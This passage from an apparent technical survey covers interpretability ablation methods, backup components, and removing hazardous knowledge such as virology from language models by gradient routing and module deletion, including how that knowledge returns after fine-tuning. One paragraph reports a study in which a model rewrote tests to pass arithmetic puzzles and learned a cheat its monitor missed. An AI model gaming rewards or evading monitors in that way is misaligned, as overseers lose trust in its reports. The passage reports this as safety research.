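McGrath and colleagues had already described the two possibilities with a toy model, $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals an input $u$. In erasure, $f$ is always $-x$. In self-repair, $f$ is zero while $x = u$ and becomes $u$ when $x$ takes any other value. Ablating $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, but erasure applies a fixed gain of $-1$ to $x$, whereas self-repair activates a component that was idle.

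A linear response does not by itself distinguish a backup from a counterweight. Gong and colleagues' proof uses the term $[q + (1-q)b]\,w$, where $q$ is 1 with the primary path and 0 without it. If $q$ varies continuously as $(1+\lambda)/2$ and the backup's activation is $b = 1$, the backup's effect is $(1-q)w = (\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\lambda)\,w$. This dormant backup obeys the affine law exactly, with a negative slope and zero effect at the intact model, where $\lambda = 1$.

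The component's effect in the intact model and its response to very small reductions from a dose of +1 would be more informative than the overall shape. The effect in the intact model is zero for a fully dormant backup and negative for a component that opposes the output. As the signal weakens, the effect should start to change immediately if the component has a standing gain, but stay flat at first and then rise if it switches on at a threshold. Ahmad and colleagues used doses of +1 and +½, and a threshold could lie between them.

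The case for a standing gain is strong for components that suppress the output. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, even without ablation, a layer typically writes a vector that partly opposes the output of the layer just before it. In Llama 3.1 8B, they scaled one layer's output between zero and twice its normal size, and the next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with it. When they removed the output, the next layer wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, most strongly in early layers. A linear response that crosses zero would produce this reversal without any switch. However, the study measured the direction of the layers' outputs, not their effect on predictions. It also found no such pattern in GPT-2, so this mechanism does not explain the backup name movers.

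Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small by swapping the names that name movers 9.6 and 9.9 carry. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the affine law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, which lowers the correct name's score in the intact model, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, and is clearly a standing counterweight. The five backups that followed the law had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13, and two others did not measurably respond.

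The backups fit the description of a counterweight less well. As a group they already help slightly in the intact model, adding 0.57 to the margin, and they help more when the name movers are removed. The definition of a counterweight allows this because it depends only on the slope. An attention direction in Mistral, for example, raises the margin by 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the core is swapped. The slopes in GPT-2 may also understate the backups' response, because name mover 10.0 was still working and because a swapped head supplies the wrong name, whereas an ablated head supplies none.

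As Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, the backups' response grew. This is evidence against the backups switching on only once all three name movers are gone, but each step removed a whole head, so the response could still have a threshold within a step. Weakening all three name movers together in small steps, without substituting another name, would test directly for a threshold.

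### A writer hidden twice

A backup can make a writer's effect zero in the intact model, and the effect then stays zero when the component that reads from the writer is removed. Suppose A writes 3 and B doubles it to 6. A backup, D, supplies 6 minus B's output, using information that does not come from A. The rest of the model adds 1.

| Already ablated | Logit with A | Logit without A | Effect of A |
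|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| B and D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the intact model, the contribution of 6 reaches the logit through A and then B, and D adds nothing. Ablating A removes B's contribution, but D replaces it, so the logit doesn't change. Ablating B also leaves the logit unchanged because D compensates, so a researcher would discard B as unnecessary. If the researcher then ablates A in the model without B, the effect is again zero, but this time because no remaining component uses A's output. This could be mistaken for a replication of the first result, in which D hid A's effect.

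The expansion over interactions shows how the two distortions combine. All three single effects are zero, and so is the interaction between A and B. A and D have an interaction of +6 because they are redundant, as do B and D. The interaction among all three is the joint effect, 6, minus the two pairwise interactions, which gives −6. A's conditional effect after removing both B and D is therefore

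$$0 + 0 + 6 - 6 = 0.$$

The +6 is the effect A gains when its backup is removed, and the −6 is the effect it loses because the component that reads its output is removed too. A test of every pair would find that A interacts with D but not with B, even though B reads A's output.

Conditional co-ablation does not reveal A here if the primary set is B. D's effect grows, so the method correctly finds the backup. A's effect is zero both before and after B is ablated, so its score is zero rather than negative, as a hidden writer's would normally be. With D as the primary set, the effects of both A and B grow from 0 to 6.

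D subtracts B's output with a fixed gain of −1, so it produces this result without a switch. That makes it both a standing counterweight in Ahmad and colleagues' sense and a backup in Gong and colleagues'. The zeros in the table depend only on how completely D compensates. If D made up 70% of any loss, ablating A in the intact model would lower the logit from 7 to 5.2, an effect of 1.8. After B's removal, A's effect would still be zero. When compensation is partial, ablating the writer therefore has a reduced but measurable effect in the intact model, which disappears once the reader is removed.

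The result also depends on where the backup gets its information. Suppose D also reads A, and supplies twice A's output minus B's contribution. Ablating A now lowers the logit from 7 to 1, whether or not B is present, because D cannot compensate for losing a signal it depends on. A's effect is hidden only when both B and D are removed.

The inhibition heads in GPT-2 small are probably closer to this second case. Rushing and Nanda report that when they fed the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names too. This suggests that both groups respond to a shared signal, which stays in the stream when the name movers are ablated. Inhibition heads also differ from A because the name movers attend more to the wrong name without them, and a backup that replaces missing name-mover output would not correct that error. A better candidate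 for a twice-hidden writer would be a component that supplies information only to the name movers, and whose loss reduces their output without making them write the wrong name.

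## Removing knowledge by removing part of a network

Developers sometimes want a model that lacks particular knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Machine unlearning usually tries to remove this knowledge by training a finished model further. Another approach is to confine the knowledge to one part of the network and delete that part. If the deleted part only used information that other parts supplied, those other parts stay in the model. In the example with A and B, A still writes its 3 after B is deleted, so later training only has to create a new component that reads it.

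### Gradient routing

An ordinarily trained model spreads knowledge over components that also do other work, which makes it hard to know what to delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead controlled where the model learned it. Training normally works backwards from the loss, calculating how a small change in each activation and weight would affect it, and then adjusts the weights. Gradient routing multiplies some of these gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. If component $v$ feeds components $u$, the masked gradient of the loss $L$ is

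$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

Training is ordinary when every $\alpha$ is 1. Setting one to 0 stops the example from training anything through that connection. The mask changes what the model learns from the example but not the model's output on it.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues tied the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream. They trained a 20-layer model with 303 million parameters on web text. Wherever the next token was "California", they set the gradient in layers 6 to 18 to zero on every stream coordinate except coordinate 0, so within those layers these examples could train only weights that affect the stream through coordinate 0.

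After training, Cloud and colleagues compared coordinate 0 with the direction that the final output matrix reads for each token. "California" was the closest match, and "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also near the top, although they had not routed those words. Adding a single number to coordinate 0 made the model write about California. They attribute the spread to related words to an effect they call absorption. Once the routed examples have created a useful feature, the model also uses it on similar examples, which leaves less error for other parts of the network to correct.

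Researchers have to search for the channels in ordinarily trained models, but here they chose the subspace in advance and know which weights the routed examples trained to write to it. Other weights may also write to it, because other examples could train any coordinate and the layers outside the range had no mask.

Suppose a neuron in layer 10 writes only to coordinate 0, and we set to zero every later weight that reads this coordinate, which is one column in each later input matrix and one in the final output matrix. If we hold the normalisation divisors fixed, the neuron meets the vanishing condition and its measured effect is exactly zero. It still responds to text about California, and a probe could still decode its output from the stream. If we left the output matrix unchanged, the neuron would keep a direct effect, probably a large one, because that matrix turns coordinate 0 into a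 higher logit for "California".

We could instead delete the weights that write to coordinate 0. If nothing else writes there and the divisors are again fixed, the model's output would be the same as after deleting the readers. But if the writers remain, training could bring the word back by changing the output matrix alone, whereas without them the model would first have to learn to produce the signal again.

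### Expand, route, ablate

To remove knowledge, Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons to some layers, train the model from scratch while steering what it learns from the target text towards those neurons, and then delete them. They steer the learning by lowering the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers on selected target tokens, sometimes below zero. After the deletion, a little further training on other text repairs incidental damage.

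The layers outside the chosen set still learn from the target text in the usual way. They can therefore learn to produce signals that the extra neurons use as input, and the components that produce those signals remain after the extra neurons are removed.

The researchers tested expand-route-ablate on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with stories about forests and trees as the target. When they labelled only some of the target stories, the method removed more than retraining on filtered data, because the filter let the unlabelled stories through. When they labelled every target story, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain. Once corrected for its general loss of performance, expand-route-ablate did only about as well as representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a conventional method that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations on target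 text.

They also routed 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts chosen to represent hazardous knowledge and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After brief further training, first on ordinary text and then on a little of the biology, the increase was 0.18 on the biology texts and 0.03 on the web text. The training had removed about nine tenths of the increase on biology. Part of this recovery was the repair of general damage, and part may have been the return of deleted knowledge, but these figures do not separate the two.

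### Masking the gradients of weights

The 2024 experiments mask the gradients of activations, which leaves a gap on the writing side. Take a neuron with reading vector $r$, writing vector $w$ and activation $h$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = w^{\top}\delta, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = h\,\delta.$$

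Setting $\partial L/\partial h$ to zero stops the example from changing $r$, whose gradient passes through $h$, but not $w$, whose gradient depends only on $h$ and $\delta$. If $h = 2$, $\delta = (-1, 0)$ and the learning rate is 0.1, one step of plain gradient descent still adds (0.2, 0) to what the neuron writes per unit of activation. The vectors $w$ form the MLP's down-projection matrix, and the same problem affects the output matrix of an attention head. Target text can therefore change what a retained neuron writes, even though the mask was meant to protect that neuron.

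Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) close this gap with selective gradient masking. They reserve some attention heads and neurons in every layer for the target knowledge. On a target example, they compute all gradients normally, then discard those for the weights that will be kept after training, including the down-projections. Masking after the gradients are computed also keeps the reserved weights' gradients correct, whereas blocking an activation changes the gradients of every weight upstream of it. While training on some of the other text, they switch off the reserved weights so that the model learns to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

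They also tried leaving the down-projections and attention output matrices open to target text while masking the rest. This improved the loss on other topics but removed less biology knowledge for a given loss on those topics. Leaving these writing weights open therefore let in knowledge that still affected the output after the deletion. The comparison cannot show whether it also let in signals that only the deleted parts read.

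Even when the retained weights are completely masked, the reserved parts still receive input from retained components. A neuron reserved for biology, for example, might use a representation of a chemical term that retained components learned from chemistry articles. In one experiment, retained components also learned from the target text directly. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and then removed the part reserved for Spanish, but they let both languages train the token embeddings, which stayed in the model.

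### Leakage and relearning

Labels are never perfect, so some target text is treated as ordinary text and can train the retained weights. Shilov and colleagues measure how much the model learns from this text by the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. They divide that number by the number of unlabeled Spanish tokens and call the result leakage. For comparison, they trained ordinary models on the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. In one run of their own method, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After they removed the reserved weights, the loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.965/144, or about 0.007. In the largest model in this test, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as long as at most 40% of the Spanish had no label. Leakage was higher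 in smaller models.

These figures are low, but leakage is measured at the output. A retained component that writes a Spanish feature only for the reserved neurons would add nothing to it, because those neurons have been removed. Shilov and colleagues also measured how strongly test examples would change each group of weights without any mask. Relative to their size, the retained weights would change almost as much for Spanish as for English, even though little Spanish ability leaked. They suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size. Changes that mainly fed the reserved neurons could produce the same pattern, though no one has tested this.

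Relearning offers a way to look beyond the current output. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it until its loss on biology matched that of a model with nothing removed:

| How they removed biology | Fine-tuning steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
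| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

RMU evidently left much of what the model needed to relearn biology. The masked model took seven times as long to relearn it as the RMU model, and at least as long as models that had never seen the labelled biology articles. If the masked model still contained writers for biology, they gave it no measurable head start over those models. Masking also slightly raised the loss on other topics, so part of the delay may be due to the model being weaker overall. In a comparison with filtered models stopped early enough to have the same general loss, the later part of the masked model's relearning curve matched that of a model with only the biology articles filtered out.

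*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) provides a more demanding case. Its method adds a small removable module to each MLP for every restricted subject, and deliberately lets some restricted text train the shared weights too. In an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, this happened with probability one half. The module is active during these updates, so the shared weights can become writers for it. Yet with a module removed, the model resisted limited fine-tuning about as well as a model trained on filtered data. If writers for the module survived, they again did little to help relearning, at least within the small fine-tuning budget tested.

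### Removable experts and adapters

Both of these methods require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) starts from already trained mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The method adds eight experts to each layer, copied from the experts that the router picks unusually often for the target text. It then trains the added experts on target text and the original ones on general text, while steering the router to keep the two apart. The attention heads, embeddings and experts that serve every token stay frozen. Finally, the method deletes the added experts and applies a light version of RMU, called cleanup.

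The table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%:

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Added experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Added experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same, after general fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Cleanup only, no deletion | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
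| The same, after general fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

Deletion alone left 30.5 to 36.6 points that cleanup then removed. Jin and colleagues attribute this remainder to the original experts and the frozen parts. The remainder still raised the score, so its writers had working readers and were not hidden. Any writers that served only the deleted experts would be in addition to these.

The clearest sign of such writers is that restoring the experts in Qwen3.5 after cleanup raised the score from 32.4% to 80.8%, with no change to any other weight. Whatever these experts read must therefore have been in the stream all along. But they may read only ordinary information, such as which technical terms appear, and hold the hazardous knowledge in their own weights.

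The rebound after fine-tuning shows that cleanup had suppressed knowledge without destroying it. The fine-tuning data excluded the life-science material, so the models are unlikely to have relearned the answers from it. In two of the three models, the score returned almost exactly to its level before cleanup. But cleanup had retrained only the experts in a few early layers, pushing the activations for target text at one chosen layer towards a random direction, and had left every later layer unchanged. The surviving knowledge could lie in those later layers, which take the damaged layers' output as input, as easily as in the early components that feed them.

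The rebound was smaller when Jin and colleagues fine-tuned with the added experts back in place and deleted them afterwards, with final scores of 42.8%, 55.0% and 41.3%. They argue that the router sends related text to the added experts, so deleting those experts also removes what the model relearned. Training may also put less pressure on the rest of the network to develop new readers while the old ones are present.

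In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026), Ward, Hu and colleagues applied gradient routing to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. Models often learn to exploit flaws in the reward instead of doing the task. The researchers added two small sets of new neurons, one of them removable, to a frozen Qwen3-8B and had it solve arithmetic puzzles that it could also pass by rewriting the test. An automatic monitor detected only one way of cheating. Flagged attempts trained only the removable set, while all others trained both.

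Before deletion, the model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of its attempts. Deleting the removable neurons cut cheating of every kind to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts instead, the model learned a cheat that the monitor missed and used it about 26% of the time. The near-zero rate is an important result about behaviour, but it doesn't test the components that feed the deleted neurons. The frozen base model still writes whatever it wrote before, and the retained neurons trained alongside the removable ones on every unflagged attempt, so the retained neurons could have learned to feed the removable ones.

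### What fast relearning can show

A small calculation shows why surviving writers speed up relearning, and why speed alone doesn't identify them. In the example, suppose A writes $a$ and B multiplies it by $r$, so the logit is $1 + ar$. In the intact model, $a = 3$ and $r = 2$, so the logit is 7. We train $a$ and $r$ by gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.05, and count the updates until $ar$ is within 10% of 6, its intact value.

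| What survives | Starting $a$ | Starting $r$ | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| The reader | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.01 | 24 |

The gradient for $r$ is proportional to $a$, and the gradient for $a$ is proportional to $r$. If either one survives, the other therefore gets a large gradient from the first update. When both are small, both gradients are small, and if both were exactly zero this model would never learn. Relearning is fast in both of the first two rows, so an observer cannot tell from the speed which half survived.

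The 50 steps of relearning after RMU are ambiguous in the same way. The writers may have survived, or the later readers may have survived while the early layers wrote noise. None of the removal experiments changes only the writers, so none isolates their contribution to relearning.

Other factors can affect the speed of relearning. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), how much a language model recovers depends strongly on the sentence structure of the new training text, so two tests of the same model can give different results. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked circuits in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters during fine-tuning and found that the circuits moved substantially, even on tasks the models already did well. Attention components shifted more than MLPs. A model could therefore relearn a task through new components, without reconnecting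 the writers it used before.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations on the same input before and after unlearning and found them nearly unchanged through the first two thirds of the layers, which is some evidence that early writers survive. But the comparison used the cosine between whole vectors, which can miss a change in a narrow channel. Deleting a signal that makes up 1% of a vector's squared length lowers the cosine only to 0.995.

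It is easier to isolate the upstream part when the network has a single final reader. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, froze image classifiers after unlearning and replaced the last layer, called the head, with a new one. If $\phi(x)$ is what the frozen layers compute for image $x$, one training step on image $x_i$ changes the prediction for $x$ by

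$$-\eta\,\bigl(\phi(x_i)^{\top}\phi(x)\bigr)\,g_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction for $x_i$. Two models can give identical predictions and still have different inner products $\phi(x_i)^{\top}\phi(x)$, because the old head ignores the difference. One update to the head can then make their predictions diverge.

The researchers compared eight unlearning methods with models retrained without the deleted images. After partial relearning, methods whose frozen features differed more from those of the retrained models also differed more from them in accuracy on the deleted images. Correcting the mismatched features reduced this accuracy gap more than a control that added random features. So in these classifiers, what the frozen layers compute affects relearning. But the methods had adjusted weights throughout the network, so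 the result does not show what survives deleting part of it.

*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in speech recognition. Models were trained on German, then switched to French until almost no usable German remained. They relearned German in 14% fewer steps than models that had heard only French. Swapping the earliest layers between the two kinds of model reduced this advantage more than swapping any other layers. This result comes closest to showing that surviving upstream parts speed up relearning. However, each swapped layer both reads and writes information, and the models lost their German through further training rather than deletion.

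Further training may also weaken writers once their reader is gone. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained a small network to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained it to stop reporting one feature. When they kept the compressing weights fixed during this second stage, restoring a single output bias brought back much of the network's ability to detect the feature, raising the chance that an input with the feature scored above one without it from 0.505 to 0.815. When the compressing weights trained at the same rate as the rest, the vector that wrote the feature shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias left that chance at 0.501. Training only the other 15 outputs could also weaken the feature, because its signal interfered with them. So even if a model relearns slowly after such training, its writers may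 have been intact when the reader was deleted.

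## Tests that can reveal a hidden writer

Relearning speed is at best indirect evidence of a writer that has lost its readers. If the intact model is still available, there are six ways to look for such a writer directly. We apply each to the two-coordinate example, where A writes 3, B adds twice that to the logit, and the rest of the model adds 1. The logit is 7 with both components in place and 1 if either is missing.

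### Ablating the writer first

The simplest test is to ablate A before removing anything else. The logit falls from 7 to 1, so A's measured effect is 6, and pruning B later doesn't change that measurement. Testing every component this way takes one run per component on each prompt, plus the intact run. This takes little compute for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but a lot for a large model, so many searches estimate the effects from gradients instead.

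A test for hidden writers should start from a normal prompt, as noising does. Denoising starts from a corrupted prompt and can miss the same writers that removing their readers would hide. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used both methods to rank GPT-2 small's heads on the indirect object task. Noising ranked all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, while denoising ranked eight of them lower than that, some as low as 139. Their corrupted prompt contains three different names, so there is no repeated name for a restored duplicate-name signal to act on.

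Ablating the writer first still doesn't reveal a writer that has a complete backup. It also doesn't show which path the effect takes, so an effect of 6 doesn't establish that A works through B.

### Measuring with the reader present and absent

To find the route, we ablate A once with B working and once with B ablated. We report both A's effect with B working, which is 6, and its conditional effect with B ablated, which is 0.

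The number of runs depends on how many reader sets we try. With one fixed set, Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation takes 288 runs to test 143 candidates. Testing every pair of heads in different layers of GPT-2 small would take 9,504 joint ablations.

The two measurements can differ in sign. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments, ablating the 118 heads outside the indirect object circuit lowered the correct name's margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but ablating the same heads raised the margin by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated. A researcher who saw only the second number would conclude that those heads harm the task.

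This test can fail if we choose the wrong reader, because removing a component that A does not feed leaves A's effect unchanged. A shrinking effect also does not prove that B reads A, as the earlier example of the gated neuron showed.

### Following the signal to the reader

We can also measure what B receives. B's input weights are (1, 0), so it reads 3 when A is working and 0 when A is ablated. This difference remains after we ablate B's output, because A still writes, so the test can detect a hidden writer inside the ablated model, provided B's input weights are still available. One run without A gives the change at the input of every later component.

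For an attention head, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, measure a writer's effect by the standard deviation, across positions, of the attention scores that the writer contributes. The average change in scores is the wrong quantity, because adding the same amount to every position's score doesn't change the attention weights. For an MLP, they use the length of the vector that the writer adds to the neurons' inputs.

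They checked these measures in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each component, they summed the measure over all later attention heads or all later MLPs. They then subtracted the component's output from the inputs of those heads or MLPs and recorded how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the summed measure and the loss in prediction quality was 0.72–0.86 for attention and 0.86–0.96 for MLPs. They tested only five components per layer, chosen to span the range of scores, so the measure probably separates components of similar strength less well. Because they summed over readers, the results also don't show how well the measure works for a single writer and reader.

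A reader may receive a signal and do nothing with it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to trace the indirect object circuit, measures what one connection contributes to the output. It takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the normal prompt and on a corrupted one, and store the activations.
2. Give B its normal input, with only A's contribution replaced by the corrupted version. All of A's other readers keep the original.
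3. Let the components after B recompute, and measure the output.

If A writes nothing on the corrupted prompt, B now receives 0 and the logit falls to 1, so the connection from A to B carries all 6. If we add the weak second reader C from the earlier example, A's connection to B carries 6 and its connection to C carries 1.5. When two writers feed the same gated neuron, patching the connection between them changes nothing.

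Each connection needs its own run, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections. B also has to be working, or the result is zero again. If A reaches B partly through a third component, holding that component at its original value understates A's influence on B.

### Restoring the reader

After a search or pruning method discards B, we can put B back and ablate A again. The logit is 7 with A and 1 without it, so A's effect returns to 6. This test takes two runs for each reader we restore.

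Restoring one reader at a time can fail when the route from A to the logit passes through more than one removed component. Suppose B's output reaches the logit only through another component, E, and the search has removed both. Restoring only B or only E leaves A's effect at zero. Since $k$ discarded components have $2^k$ combinations, it takes fewer tests to restore everything at once and, if A's effect returns, remove the components again in groups to see which ones the effect depends on.

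We have to restore B as a working component. If we only pin B, meaning we fix its output at the stored value of 6, the logit is 7 with or without A, and A stays hidden. Backups, however, should be pinned. The earlier backup D adds 0 in the intact model. If we pin D at 0, keep B working and ablate A, the logit falls from 7 to 1. To reveal a writer hidden by both a backup and a missing reader, we have to pin the backup and restore the reader.

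### Averaging over ablated sets

A's credit depends on which components are already gone, so one can average over all possible orders of removal. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the components in $S$ are working. Among $n$ components, forming the set $N$, the Shapley value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

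In the example, whichever of A and B is removed first gets credit for the full 6, and the other gets 0. Averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 3, so A gets some credit and the credits add up to the total effect of 6. But the average doesn't show how the two components are related, because two redundant components that can each supply the whole 6 also get 3 each, as do two independent components that add 3 each. Each component's credit also gets smaller as the route gets longer, since each one in a chain of $k$ gets only $6/k$.

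The exact calculation needs $2^n$ ablated models. That is feasible for very small groups. For example, the 2026 paper *Circuit Fingerprints* divides a head's importance among its query, key and value inputs, which takes eight combinations. The 12 heads of one GPT-2 layer have 4,096 subsets, and all 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

Researchers therefore sample random orders, each of which takes $n$ runs. In the example, each order gives A either 6 or 0, so the average over $m$ orders has a standard error of $3/\sqrt{m}$. With 144 components, a standard error of 0.3 would take 100 orders, or 14,400 runs per prompt.

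*Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) introduced two shortcuts, and *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) uses versions of both. One stops sampling a head once an error bound settles, with a chosen probability, whether its value is positive, so the size of the value may remain uncertain. The other abandons each order once fewer than half of the heads remain. This saves runs but changes the quantity. With many components, A's removal comes before B's in three quarters of the cases that the sampling still covers. If we average over those cases only, we get:

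| | B reads A | A and B are redundant | A and B add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of A in the intact model | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley value of A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value of A, orders stopped halfway | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The shortened average is biased towards the intact model, so it estimates the Shapley value poorly but is better at detecting writers whose readers would otherwise be ablated.

Another way to reduce the number of runs is to train a substitute for the model that takes less compute. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) zeroed random subsets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three layers at a time, and recorded the model's accuracy on history questions. They fitted decision trees to predict accuracy from which heads were left on, then calculated the interactions between heads from the trees. Their experiments on input text used up to $8n\log_2 n$ subsets for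 $n$ parts of the text. At that rate, the 96 heads in three layers would need about 5,000 subsets.

They measure error by $R^2$, the share of the variation across random subsets that the substitute predicts. These subsets usually leave out about half of the parts, so a high $R^2$ is weak evidence of accuracy near the intact model. In a chain of four components with an effect of 6, each component's average effect across such subsets is 0.75, while its Shapley value is 1.5. The trees also do worse when a large interaction has no smaller interactions among its members. In Llama, interactions grew in the deeper layers, especially between heads of the same layer. Those heads cannot read one another, so most of that growth does not come from one head reading what another writes.

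ProxySPEX keeps only the largest terms, enough to cover 95% of the total squared size of all terms. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) avoids dropping terms by calculating the desired score directly from the trees. This could matter for long routes, because a chain of $k$ components spreads its effect evenly over $2^k$ terms.

Some shortcuts rely on assumptions that fail when a writer is hidden. *MinShap* (2026) assumes that a component with no effect in a small working set will still have none when the set grows, and lists redundancy, nonlinear interactions and reconfiguration after ablation as possible exceptions. A serial connection from A to B is also an exception, because restoring A has no effect while B is missing but adds 6 once B is back.

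What the method scores also matters. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, computes Shapley-like values from single heads and pairs only. The values come from the entropy of the position each head attends to most, without any ablation, so a head can score high even if no component reads its output. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal. Random removal sometimes raised perplexity less when at most about 12% of the heads were removed.

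*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly corrupts a random set of components, pins a random selection of later ones at their normal values, lets the rest recompute, and averages the results. Ordinary noising gave GPT-2's name movers a score of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. The new method scored the name movers higher, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

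This corrects for backups, but pinning a reader hides the writer that feeds it. If a third of the draws corrupt B, a third pin it and a third leave it free, A contributes 0 in the first two cases and 6 in the third, an average of 2.

Sampling enough sets for every component takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained a ranking. Their program, JuntaLearner, draws sets of components, measures the damage from corrupting each set and adjusts the ranking by gradient descent, moving from large sets to small ones. The compute required does not grow with the number of candidates. On three models of up to 8 billion parameters, removing its circuits did more damage than removing those found by the gradient-based methods, and at least as much as removing those found by exact single-head ablation. But the damage from corrupting A and B together is 6, no more than from corrupting B alone,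 so adding A to a set that already contains B does not increase the damage. The small sets late in training should help here, because the damage from corrupting A alone is also 6.

### Listing possible readers from the weights

The weights show, without running the model, which components could read A. A writes along (1, 0). The dot product of this direction with B's input weights, (1, 0), is 1, and its dot product with the output matrix's weights, (0, 1), is 0. Only B can therefore read A, so a test of A in a model without B will give zero.

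In a trained model, the coupling coefficient ranks the candidates using some matrix multiplication, which can make the joint ablations practical. Wang's map of GPT-2 small has 1,051 strong links between heads, so testing only the linked pairs takes at most 1,051 joint ablations instead of 9,504. Testing only these pairs can miss a writer with many weak readers. The list of links also includes some that play no part in the task being studied, and it leaves out effects through normalisation. It is most useful for deciding which readers to keep in place and which pairs to ablate together.

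### Why the replacement value matters

Every ablation result above depends on what replaces the component's output. Suppose A writes 3 on half of all inputs and nothing on the rest, and we ablate it on an input where it writes 3:

| Replacement for A's output | Logit | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 6 |
| Average over all inputs, 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Output from an input where A writes nothing | 1 | 6 |
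| Output from another input where A writes 3 | 7 | 0 |

In the last row, A looks useless even though B is working, because the replacement carries the same signal. This happens in GPT-2 small, where Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared replacements from prompts with three different names and from prompts with the two names swapped. Swapping the names keeps the repetition, so the induction heads' signal hardly changes, and all four induction heads fall outside the top 26 heads. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the replacement prompt repeats no name.

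Zero and mean ablation can also give conflicting evidence about which component matters. In a small experiment on Gemma-2-2B in May 2026, a researcher looked for the head that drives an induction feature. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the stream as a combination of thousands of learned features, few of which are active at once. Zeroing head 3 of layer 12 cut the feature's activation by 57%, while zeroing head 6 cut it by only 12%, so head 3 seemed to be the source. But when the researcher replaced each head's output with its average, the activation rose by 7% for head 3 and 1% for head 6.

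Head 3 may supply only a constant that the feature needs, or the model may behave erratically when the head's output is exactly zero. The experiment covered one layer of one model and did not try resampling, so disagreements this large may be unusual. The choice between zero and mean ablation seems to matter less for whole circuits. Li and Subramani repeated their zero ablations with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions across six tasks. They also subtracted the damage caused by ablating random components of the same number and type, which is a useful control for either method.

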